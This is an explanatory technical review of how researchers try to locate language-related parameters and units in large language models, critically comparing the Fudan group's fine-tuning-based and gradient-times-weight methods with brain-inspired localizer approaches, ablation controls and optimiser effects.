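# Locating the language parameters of large language models: fine-tuning and localizer methods compared

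## What it means to locate language in a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Jurafsky and Martin's *N-gram Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" is likely to come next and "refrigerator" is very unlikely. Depending on the sentence, predicting the next word can require grammar, a fact, a guess about what somebody intends, or arithmetic. A model that learns to predict text therefore develops many abilities that have little to do with language itself. Researchers have asked whether all these abilities use the same parts of the model or whether some small part is used only for language.

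Engineers are interested in locating language in a model because a model that trains further on new text often loses older skills. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that freezing a small set of parameters tied to language reduces this forgetting. Neuroscientists are interested because many of them hold that the human brain contains a network of areas that responds to language and little else. They would like to know whether language models, which have a very different origin, develop the same arrangement.

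### Parameters, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If h₀ is the vector at the start and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are what the layers add, the stream after layer n is

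hₙ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the residual stream in two steps, first attention and then a feed-forward block. Attention heads read the stream at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), these components pass information across layers and positions only through the stream.

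Both steps consist largely of matrix multiplications. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) sorts the matrices into those that read from the stream and those that write to it. In attention, the query, key and value matrices read from the stream. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the matches into weights, and takes a weighted sum of the values. An output matrix then writes the result back to the stream. This lets the verb in "The keys on the cabinet are" depend on "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. In the feed-forward block of many recent models, a "gate" matrix and an "up" matrix read the stream and together produce a longer list of hidden values, called neurons, and a "down" matrix writes back to the stream.

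The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and after training they stay the same for every input. An activation is a value the model computes while it processes a particular input. For example, a weight of 0.5 in a down matrix might connect one neuron to one coordinate of the stream. The neuron might have an activation of 4 on a Spanish sentence, which adds 2 to that coordinate, and an activation of 0 on a line of computer code, which adds nothing.

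The distinction between parameters and units matters when somebody claims to have found language in "1% of the model". Meta's LLaMA-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, so 1% of them is 80 million numbers. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) instead counts units, which are the coordinates of the residual stream at the output of each layer. The same model has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 coordinates, which gives 131,072 units, and 1% of those is about 1,300. Removing a unit is also much coarser than removing a weight. Setting a weight to zero removes one connection, while setting a unit to zero at every position erases the sum of everything the model has added to that coordinate so far, although later layers can write to it again.

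### Specific to language, or to one language

"Language-specific" has two easily confused senses in this literature. A part of a model may be "specific to language", meaning that it supports language rather than other abilities. Without it, the model would no longer continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", but it would still complete "86 + 15 =" correctly. Or a part may be "specific to one language", so that removing it ruins the model's Russian but not its Spanish.

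Being specific to language and being specific to one language are separate properties, and neither implies the other. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* describes a core region of roughly 1% of the parameters, whose removal damages linguistic competence in general, and single-language regions, whose removal damages particular languages. The core region is not specific to one language. Determining whether it is specific to language requires testing the model on something other than language. Testing more languages cannot settle this, because a model that has stopped working altogether also fails in every language.

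### Perplexity

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose that a text has three tokens and that the model, reading from left to right, gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the inverse of that is a perplexity of 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ the formula is

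perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

and the quantity inside the outer brackets is the loss that training tries to reduce. Now let some damage to the model cut the third probability from 1/8 to 1/8,000. The product falls to 1/64,000 and the perplexity rises to 40, a tenfold increase from one badly predicted token. An even guess over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a perplexity of exactly 32,000, so a model that scores above that is doing worse than blind guessing.

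Perplexity is hard to compare across languages. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured an undamaged LLaMA2-7B's perplexity as 8.4 on English text and 3.8 on Greek. The model is very unlikely to be better at Greek. A more plausible explanation is that its tokenizer splits Greek words into many small pieces, most of which are easy to guess from the piece before. Perplexity is informative when compared on the same text before and after the model is damaged.

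A more serious limitation is that Zhao and colleagues measure linguistic competence by perplexity, which depends on every token in a text, including the answer to a sum and the name of a capital city. A rise in perplexity therefore shows that prediction got worse, but not which ability failed. Grammar benchmarks are narrower. BLiMP, for example, consists of pairs such as "John has never been to Paris" and the ungrammatical "John has ever been to Paris". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

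### Zeroing, and what it can prove

Researchers commonly find out what part of a model does by setting it to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do. They call this zeroing, ablation or, borrowing from medicine, a lesion. An article from EPFL, AlKhamissi's university in Switzerland, compares this to a stroke that destroys a patient's language but spares other abilities.

A lesion needs a control, since removing any 1% of a model might do harm. The standard control is to zero an equal number of parameters or units at random. If the random lesion does little harm and the chosen lesion does a lot, the chosen part is important. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second control, which zeroes the units that are least active during the task. Neither control shows what the chosen part is important for.

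Three properties need separate tests. A part is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it. It is sufficient if it supports the ability alone, with the rest of the model out of action. It is selective if its removal harms that ability more than others. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that a model gives the following scores:

| Condition | Grammar (guessing scores 50%) | Arithmetic (guessing scores near 0%) |
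|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90% | 80% |
| Random 1% set to zero | 89% | 79% |
| Chosen 1% set to zero | 51% | 2% |

The chosen part is necessary for grammar, because performance drops to guessing without it, while the random lesion has almost no effect. It is not selective for language, because arithmetic collapses as well. Every computation in the model may depend on it, so calling it a language region would be a mistake. The grammar results alone would have wrongly suggested that it was one. The table does not test sufficiency, which would require keeping the chosen 1% and removing everything else.

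Even if arithmetic had survived, grammar might simply be the more fragile of the two abilities. A double dissociation would address this doubt by adding a second lesion, elsewhere, that harms arithmetic but spares grammar. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes outputs of this kind. When the neurons for language tasks were disabled, the models made errors of syntax and word form but mostly reasoned as before. When the neurons for physical reasoning were disabled, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

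*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes a problem with zeroing. Activations and weights are seldom zero in normal operation, so a zero can push later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Performance may then drop because the value is unusual, not because the part is missing. Replacing an activation with its average over many inputs disrupts the model less. It is better still to use the activation from a similar input that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent for parameters, which is a problem for any method that looks for language in the weights.

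### The language network in the human brain

The idea of a separate part for language comes from neuroscience. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, that are active when people understand or produce speech, writing or sign. These areas look similar across languages, including the different languages of a multilingual speaker, so in the terms above they are specific to language but not to any particular language.

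The exact position of the brain's language network varies from person to person, so researchers find it in each brain with a localizer, a fixed contrast between two sets of stimuli. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* (Tuckute, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A participant lies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, and reads sentences such as "THE SPEECH THAT THE POLITICIAN PREPARED WAS TOO LONG FOR THE MEETING". In other blocks, the participant reads strings of pronounceable non-words, like "FICK PRELL PRONT". Each item has twelve words or non-words, which appear one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. For each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, the analysis computes a t-value, which expresses how reliably the response to sentences exceeds the response to non-words. Within each of five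 broad areas defined from earlier participants' scans, the researchers keep the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values. They can then measure how those voxels respond to other tasks, such as a memory task with flashing squares.

In such tests the network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to music, arithmetic or any of the other non-linguistic tasks that Fedorenko and colleagues compare. The causal evidence comes from brain damage. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes how people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Activity in the network does not by itself show that a task depends on it. Fedorenko and colleagues note that judging the meaning of pictures activates the language network to some degree in healthy adults,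 yet patients with severe aphasia do the task without impairment.

Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people. They argue that the language network supports formal competence, while functional competence also depends on other systems. The corresponding question for a model is whether a lesion can remove formal competence and leave functional competence intact.

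Some neuroscientists do not accept the separation. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the localizer circular because researchers use it to define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for selectivity. They add that averaging over tens of thousands of voxels exaggerates the selectivity, and they doubt that the network would understand text if it were cut out and kept alive in a vat. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call the idea of a single, unified language network a misconception. One of their examples is the remark "It is cold in here", which is often a request to close the window. A listener can understand that request only with the help of brain systems for inferring what other people are thinking.

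The charge of circularity is the weaker part of this case. A contrast between sentences and non-words doesn't guarantee a low response to arithmetic, and Fedorenko and colleagues use separate data to define the regions and to measure them. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko have since found a very similar network without any localizer. According to Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026), they looked only at which regions rise and fall in activity together, in 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people, and the result held even after they discarded all the data from language tasks. The critics have a stronger case about extent. *The Extended Language Network* identifies 17 further areas outside the core that respond to both spoken and written language, though even with these the total is a small fraction of the brain's grey matter. The two sides also disagree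 partly about what counts as "language", since Forkel and Hagoort would include a request to close the window, while Mahowald and colleagues would class it as functional competence.

Whether the brain has a separate part for language does not settle whether a transformer has one. Hanna and colleagues therefore treat the distinction between formal and functional competence as a hypothesis to test in models and make no claim about the brain. Researchers have looked for the language part of a model in two main ways. The fine-tuning approach trains a finished model further on text in chosen languages and selects parameters by how they behave during that training, for example those that change least. The localizer approach requires no further training and selects the units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of non-words.

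## Parameters that change least during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning approach dates to October 2023, when Zhao and colleagues tried to explain why a LLaMA model switched languages mid-sentence without losing the meaning. They had trained the model, which knew little Chinese, on a few thousand Chinese instructions and answers, and its replies slid from Chinese into English, Japanese or Russian. They guessed that the model has a region for language in general, which stores patterns common to all languages separately from the words of any one language.

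To find it, they took LLaMA2 in its 7B and 13B versions and fine-tuned it separately on Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, with 100,000 samples of each. The training was ordinary next-word prediction. They then compared every weight with its value before training:

relative change = |w_after − w_before| / |w_before|

About 0.98% of the weights changed by no more than 3% of their original value in all six languages, and about 16.4% changed by at least 5% in all six. Zhao and colleagues proposed that the stable group is the core region for language. For their experiments, they ranked the weights by how much they had changed and selected the 1%, 3% or 5% that had changed least. They used the most-changed weights and a random set of the same size as controls.

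### Damage to the least-changed weights

In the 7B model, damaging the least-changed 1% of parameters raised perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000, while damaging the most-changed 1% or a random 1% left it at 6.8. In the 13B model, the figures were about 62,000 and 6.0 for both controls. Zhao and colleagues write that they "perturbed" the weights but do not define the word. In the follow-up, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, the group set weights to zero.

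The evaluation then covered 30 languages, 24 of which had played no part in choosing the weights. With 3% of the 7B model's weights damaged, perplexity rose above 25,000 in all of them. It went from 8.4 to about 25,000 in English and from 3.8 to about 449,000 in Greek. In most of the languages, perplexity exceeded 32,000, the level expected from uniform random guessing. The damaged model was confidently wrong, which looks more like noisy output than the loss of a language.

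The least-changed weights cluster in certain rows and columns of the matrices. Disturbing five of these rows or columns per matrix in the 7B model raised perplexity to about 64,000, compared with 6.6 for five random ones. In the 13B model, changing a single well-chosen weight was enough to damage the model.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that knowledge is stored outside the core region. Their evidence is that two versions of LLaMA 7B, further trained on 30 billion and 100 billion tokens of Chinese, wrote much better Chinese than the original but scored about the same on the Chinese exam benchmarks C-Eval and Gaokao-Bench. This gives reason to think that more language training does not add knowledge. But it is weak evidence about where knowledge is, because they did not damage the core region and then test the model's remaining knowledge.

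### The relearning test

A model that fails in 30 languages may have lost its language ability, or it may have stopped working altogether. To learn more, Zhao and colleagues tested how a damaged model recovers. They damaged 1% of the weights, trained the model on Chinese text from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and measured perplexity on other Chinese text and on English. In one condition they froze the damaged weights, so any recovery had to come from the other weights. In another they trained all the weights, including the damaged ones. As a control, they damaged and froze the 1% of weights that had changed most during fine-tuning.

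| Chinese training samples | Least-changed, frozen: Chinese | Least-changed, frozen: English | Least-changed, free to train: Chinese | Least-changed, free to train: English | Most-changed, frozen: Chinese | Most-changed, frozen: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73,408 | 31,760 | 73,408 | 31,760 | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| 2,000 | 4,425 | 28,372 | 6.3 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| 5,000 | 360 | 441,159 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
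| 10,000 | 226 | 1,979,024 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 15.7 |
| 20,000 | 22.9 | 9,859 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| 50,000 | 7.2 | 1,276 | 5.7 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 20.1 |

When the damaged weights were frozen, training on 50,000 samples restored Chinese almost fully but left English at 1,276. Both languages recovered when those weights could be trained. The pattern was stronger when 5% of the weights were damaged. With those weights frozen, Chinese reached only 20.9 and English stayed near 13,900.

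Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that when the core region is disabled, the model has to rebuild the rules of language elsewhere, and because it is trained only on Chinese, those rules fit Chinese. When the region can be trained, in their view, the model rebuilds the general rules there, and these also work for English.

The speed of the recovery makes this hard to accept as it stands. After training on 2,000 Chinese samples and no English ones, the model's English perplexity was already down to 13.9, slightly better than the control's 15.0 at the start. The model could not have learned English words from Chinese text, so nearly all of its English must have survived in the undamaged 99% of parameters, unusable until something else worked again. That could be a set of grammatical rules common to all languages, relearned from 2,000 samples, or something more mundane, such as weights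 that keep the values in the residual stream within the range that later layers expect. If those weights were disrupted, every language would fail at once. If they could train, a short period on any text would restore them, and with them the other languages. If they were frozen, the other weights would adjust to compensate on the only text they see, at the expense of other languages.

So damage to any generally needed weights would probably look the same. The control doesn't rule this out, because damaging the most-changed weights hardly hurt the model and left little to recover from. A better control would damage the model equally badly in another way, for instance by targeting a much larger random set of weights, and then compare the recoveries. Testing arithmetic or computer code before and after would be better still.

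Training on Chinese alone also causes some of the English loss. In the last row of the table, English has got worse even in the two conditions where the model works well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) measured how far the weights of LLaMA-2 7B drift during further training on a new language. The weights moved further in the first 10 steps without English data than in the whole run with it. The Fudan group repeated the relearning test with a different way of choosing the weights and continued to 200,000 Chinese samples. By then, English perplexity was about 5,300 in the frozen condition and 488 in the control. Freezing the damaged weights clearly makes English worse, but by that stage both models have lost most of their English.

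### Why language weights should stay still

Zhao and colleagues also give an argument for looking at stable weights. During its original training, the model learned rules of sound, word form, syntax and meaning that characterise human languages. New text in Arabic or Korean follows the same basic rules, so the weights that hold them should change little during fine-tuning on that text.

Even if language weights are stable during fine-tuning, a weight's stability doesn't show that it is a language weight, because weights with other functions would be stable too. For example, a model fine-tuned on Korean novels also doesn't need to change how it copies a name from earlier in the text, keeps track of word position or adds two numbers.

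A weight may also stay unchanged because the training text never uses it. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and it is zero for the part of the vocabulary table that stores a character absent from the text. Unused weights cannot explain the results by themselves, since removing them would do no harm. But a weight that the model badly needs can also have a gradient near zero, if it already has its best value.

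*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) found the largest changes in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, the output matrix, which turns vectors back into token probabilities, and feed-forward gate matrices in the middle and later layers. The first two would be expected to change because they deal directly with Tibetan tokens. These results are consistent with the idea that parameters common to all languages change little, but equally consistent with the idea that all parameters unrelated to Tibetan change little, whether or not they are involved in language.

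### Large weights and relative change

Another difficulty is that relative change divides the change in a weight by the weight's size, so a large weight can change as much as a small one and still count as stable.

How much this matters depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest rule moves a weight by the learning rate times its gradient. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving out some small corrections, the step is

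step = learning rate × m / √v

If the gradient holds steady, m and √v are about equal in size, and each step moves the weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) uses the same rule of thumb. When the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks and the steps get smaller. The step size does not depend on the size of the weight.

Suppose fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.0005. A weight of 0.5 then changes by 0.1%, and a weight of 0.005 changes by 10%. Only weights above about 0.017 in absolute value pass the 3% test, so the test sorts the weights by size. A movement of 0.0005 is realistic. In a later experiment, the Fudan group trained on 100,000 sentences in batches of 256, or about 390 steps, at learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.000005. Ten full steps in one direction at the higher rate, or a hundred at the lower, add up to 0.0005.

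That this happened in the original experiment is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues name no optimiser or learning rate and do not report how large their least-changed weights are. Their numbers also rule out the simplest version, in which every weight moves equally far in every language. A weight that changed by more than 5% in one language would then have done so in all six. But 5.3% of the weights stayed under 5% in all six languages, 16.4% went over it in all six, and about 78% went over it in some languages but not others, so the movements must have varied a great deal.

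Even when weights move unevenly, the criterion still favors large ones, and requiring stability in six languages strengthens this preference. If the results for the six languages are independent, a weight with a 50% chance of passing the 3% test in each language passes all six 1.6% of the time. If movements also follow a bell curve, a weight about 2.4 times as large passes each test 90% of the time and all six 53% of the time. Its size alone makes it 34 times as likely to end up in the core region.

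Large weights may also change less because large gradients tend to fall on small weights. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned BERT-base, an older language model, to judge grammaticality. They also found it in an image model, and it was stronger in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. The match is loose, since even the smallest 10% of the image model's weights did not include all of the 0.001% with the largest gradients. Zhou and colleagues suggest that large weights hold important features from the original training, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues believe. But they mean any features the model learned, and in the image model these had nothing to do with language.

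Shiromani's measurements give little support to the idea that a weight's movement is informative regardless of its size. For each stage of training, he compared how far weights moved with how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in them. A score of 1 means no relation. The scores were between 0.93 and 1.08 for two long stretches of Olmo-3-7B's original training, and between 1.2 and 1.3 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. If anything, sensitive weights moved slightly more than others, whereas the argument for the core region needs them to move less. These scores are averages over whole matrices, so they could mask a special group of weights that barely moved. Still, if the distance a weight moves is such a poor guide to its importance, relative change probably succeeds in finding vital weights in large part because it divides by the weight's size.

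The size of the weights also matters when the experimenter removes them. Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?* that changing one entry of a matrix by δ changes the output by δ times the corresponding input, whatever the entry was before. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its full size, so removing a weight of 0.5 disturbs the output a hundred times as much as removing one of 0.005, given the same input. Removing a random 1% of the weights is therefore much less disruptive than removing the largest 1%. In a matrix whose entries follow a bell curve, the largest 1% account for about 8% of the total squared size.

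That is still too little to explain a perplexity of 71,000. Damaging a random 5% of the 7B model raised perplexity only to 12.5, so damaging 8% would hardly have been catastrophic. A weight's size alone is also a poor guide to whether that single weight is vital. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing the two largest weights in each of five models changed practically nothing. In five other models, zeroing one to six weights chosen for the extreme activations they produce destroyed the model's predictions. However, two weights are far fewer than 1% of a model, which is tens of millions of weights.

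Another result from Zhao and colleagues also counts against a pure size effect. If size alone determined which weights changed most, those weights should be mostly tiny, and zeroing them should do less harm than zeroing random ones. But in the 7B model, damaging the most-changed 5% raised perplexity to 28.1, compared with 12.5 for a random 5%. In the 13B model, the two were about equal. Either the perturbation was something other than zeroing, or the most-changed weights are not just the small ones.

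The most likely explanation is that selecting for the smallest relative change favours large weights, and that the tens of millions of weights selected include some on which the whole model depends. Checking this would take no fine-tuning. One could rank the original model's weights by size, count how many of the largest 1% fall in the core region, and zero a control set with the same spread of sizes from outside it. Zhao and colleagues did neither. They did repeat the selection for the 13B model with only 10,000 samples per language, and damaging the least-changed 1% was again devastating, with perplexity at about 32,000. This result would be expected if the region is real, but also if the selection depended mostly on how large the weights were before fine-tuning.

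### What training leaves unchanged depends on the recipe

Rounding can prevent large weights from changing at all during fine-tuning. Many people store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Larger numbers in this format are spaced further apart, so a small update to a large weight is lost in rounding. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, calculates that this happens to any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. An update of 0.00001 cannot change any weight above about 0.004, and 88% of the weights in the part of a robot-control model that Singh trained were above that size.

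To avoid losing small updates to rounding, training usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a more precise 32-bit format, where the updates can add up, but common software often omits this copy. Shiromani calculated that without it, 36–46% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, can never change at a learning rate of 0.00005. The share rises to about 90% at a tenth of that rate and 99% at a hundredth. The weights that can't change are the large ones. Anyone who looked for a language region among the stable weights of a model trained without the 32-bit copy would be seeing the effects of rounding.

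Zhao and colleagues don't give their number format, but rounding can have frozen very few of their weights. A weight frozen by rounding changes by 0%, and only 0.008% of their weights changed by less than 1% in all six languages, so rounding can have frozen at most that share. They must have kept a higher-precision copy of the weights or used a learning rate high enough that updates weren't rounded away.

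Other fine-tuning recipes leave much more of a model unchanged. *TopoTuner* (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and only 15–31% of the weights moved by more than a millionth. The average relative change was still 13–26%, probably because most of the weights that moved were tiny. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% of weights exactly as they were, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, left 36–92%. When a third of the weights have not changed at all, they all tie for least changed, so "the 1% that changed least" does not identify a specific set of weights.

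How the model is stored afterwards matters less here, because rounding hides changes of a fraction of a percent, well under the 3% threshold. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), small updates build up in a precise copy of the weights until they show in the rounded weights, although larger weights need proportionally larger changes.

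More recent work on protecting a model's old abilities chooses which weights to freeze by their importance to those abilities, not by how little they change. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) runs a small sample of text in the original language, for example 500 items, through the model before any new training, then freezes the weights that matter for it. Aguilar tried several such rules while teaching Qwen3-1.7B a set of 150 invented facts, and measured the model's lowest score on three older multiple-choice tests, which was 0.58 before training. With attention frozen throughout, the score after training was 0.43 when a random 35% of the feed-forward weights were also frozen, and 0.51 when those weights were chosen by their squared gradients on a few short prompts. Choosing them by input activity worked about as well.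 Weights differ in how much they need protection, and researchers can measure this directly without waiting to see which ones change.

### Looking for a skill in the weights that change most

It seems just as natural to assume the opposite, that what a model learns in training should be in the weights that training changed. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, a few months before Zhao and colleagues published their paper. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small English model, on 13 tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews, and asked which of the changed weights carried the new skill.

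Their test, which they call grafting, takes the original model and copies in a few of the fine-tuned weights. With a mask γ that is 1 for the weights to copy and 0 for all others, the grafted model is

w_grafted = γ × w_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) × w_original

If the grafted model does the task nearly as well as the fine-tuned one, the copied changes are sufficient, given the rest of the original model. Choosing the weights that moved furthest as γ worked badly, especially when the set was small. Panigrahi and colleagues used those weights only as a starting point, then ran a short optimisation that added and dropped weights to reduce errors on the task. The resulting masks covered at most 0.01% of the model, fewer than 8,500 weights, and recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned one 92.3%. On a harder task, deciding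 whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned one 88.0%.

The learned masks shared many weights with the starting set, so the size of a weight's movement was of some use in choosing the mask, though how much depended on the optimiser. Most of these experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves a weight in proportion to its gradient. With AdamW, no small mask worked well unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because AdamW moves nearly every weight by a similar amount, which spreads the changes over the whole model, and the penalty pulls most weights back towards their starting values.

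The few thousand grafted weights do not perform the task by themselves. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the mask to zero instead of their original values, the skill vanished even when they kept 90% of the model. RoBERTa had already learned English before fine-tuning, and grafting can only locate what fine-tuning added.

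## Parameters the loss is most sensitive to during fine-tuning

In 2024 the Fudan group studied the same two LLaMA2 models again, using the same six languages and the same amount of text, but selected the weights differently. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* ranks each weight by how much the model's predictions would change without it, whereas the first study ranked weights by how little they changed during training. The main finding is nearly the same, that about 1% of the parameters form a core region that every language needs, but the group does not compare the two rankings. The new paper also looks for weights that matter for only one language, which the first study did not.

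### From removing a weight to gradient times weight

Let L be the model's loss on some text and L₀ its loss on the same text after weight w is set to zero. The importance of the weight is the size of the difference:

importance = |L₀ − L|

Measuring this directly would mean testing the 7B model about seven billion times, each time with a different weight missing. A Taylor expansion avoids this by estimating the loss at a nearby point from its derivatives at the current one. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, then

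change in loss ≈ g × δ + ½ × h × δ²

Here g is the gradient and h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero means that δ = −w, so

L₀ − L ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the same expression for a single weight. Dropping the second term and ignoring the sign leaves the importance score:

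importance score = |g × w|

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, delivers g for all the weights at once. (The Fudan group writes the expansion around w = 0, which strictly calls for the gradient of a model that has already lost the weight. Backpropagation gives the gradient at the current value, as in the version above.)

The score comes from pruning, where engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) used the square of this score in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* to find the filters, or groups of weights, that an image classifier could most easily do without. Their estimates had a correlation of over 93% with a reliable measure of the filters' true importance. But they removed the lowest-scoring filters, usually about 2% at a time, and retrained in between because a filter's importance changes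 as others are removed. The Fudan group removes tens of millions of the highest-scoring weights at once.

Three invented weights show what the score gets right and where it can fail:

| Weight | Value w | Gradient g | Curvature h | Importance score | Change in loss on removal, with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.01 | −2 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.0205 |
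| C | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |

For A and B, the score is close to the actual change in loss. B's gradient is ten times as large as A's, but removing B changes the loss less because B's value is so small. C ranks last because training has already brought it to its best value, so its gradient and score are both zero. Yet removing C raises the loss the most, by 1.6, which multiplies perplexity by about 5.

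Weights like C should be common, because the average gradient in a well-trained model should be near zero for most weights. For this reason, *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) drops the first term of the expansion and keeps the second, while the importance score does the opposite.

The score works better in practice because the gradient of a trained weight is zero only on average. Suppose C has a gradient of +3 on one batch and −3 on the next. The gradients average 0, but the score is 2.4 on both batches, and the scores add up when the absolute value is taken before summing. The Fudan group sums scores over training in all six languages. Molchanov and colleagues show that the average of the squared score at convergence measures how much the gradient varies between examples, which is related to curvature. So the accumulated score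 can recover some of the information in the missing second term. LLaMA2 had also been trained on little Arabic or Korean, so many of its weights were probably not yet at their best values for those languages.

The score still measures only the effect of small changes to one weight at a time. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) prove in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* that gradient times weight is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it measures how fast the loss changes when the weight grows or shrinks by a small percentage. Zeroing a weight is a 100% change, and one weight's score doesn't measure the effect of zeroing its neighbours too.

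### "Top" and "Bottom" change places

The two Fudan papers use the same labels for opposite things, which makes their tables easy to misread:

| Label | 2023: ranked by relative change | 2024: ranked by importance score |
|---|---|---|
| "Top" | Changed most; damage does little harm | Highest score; removal destroys the model |
| "Bottom" | Changed least; damage destroys the model | Lowest score; removal does almost nothing |

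The vital region is labeled "Bottom" in the 2023 paper, where it means the weights that changed least, and "Top" in the 2024 paper, where it means the weights that scored highest. Damaging the opposite group also had different effects in the two papers. In the 2023 paper's 7B model, damaging the most-changed 5% of weights did more harm than damaging a random 5%. In the 2024 paper, removing the lowest-scoring 5% changed perplexity by no more than about 1% in all 30 languages.

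### Do both methods select large weights?

Neither Fudan paper reports how many weights the two vital regions share, and there seems to be no published measurement of this overlap.

There are reasons to expect some overlap between the two regions. Both concentrate in certain rows and columns of the matrices, and both papers identify coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the 13B model's residual stream as the most damaging to disturb. Both criteria also depend on weight size. Relative change divides by the weight, so large weights tend to look stable, and the importance score multiplies by it, so large weights tend to score high.

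But a large weight with a small gradient can still score low. Because the score is gradient times weight, whichever factor varies more from weight to weight has more influence on the ranking. Zhou and colleagues found in BERT that large gradients usually belong to small weights, which would partly cancel the advantage of size. Datta and colleagues compared ways of choosing weights in three newer models. Performance collapsed when they zeroed up to two weights per million, chosen by gradient times weight. Zeroing the same number chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage.

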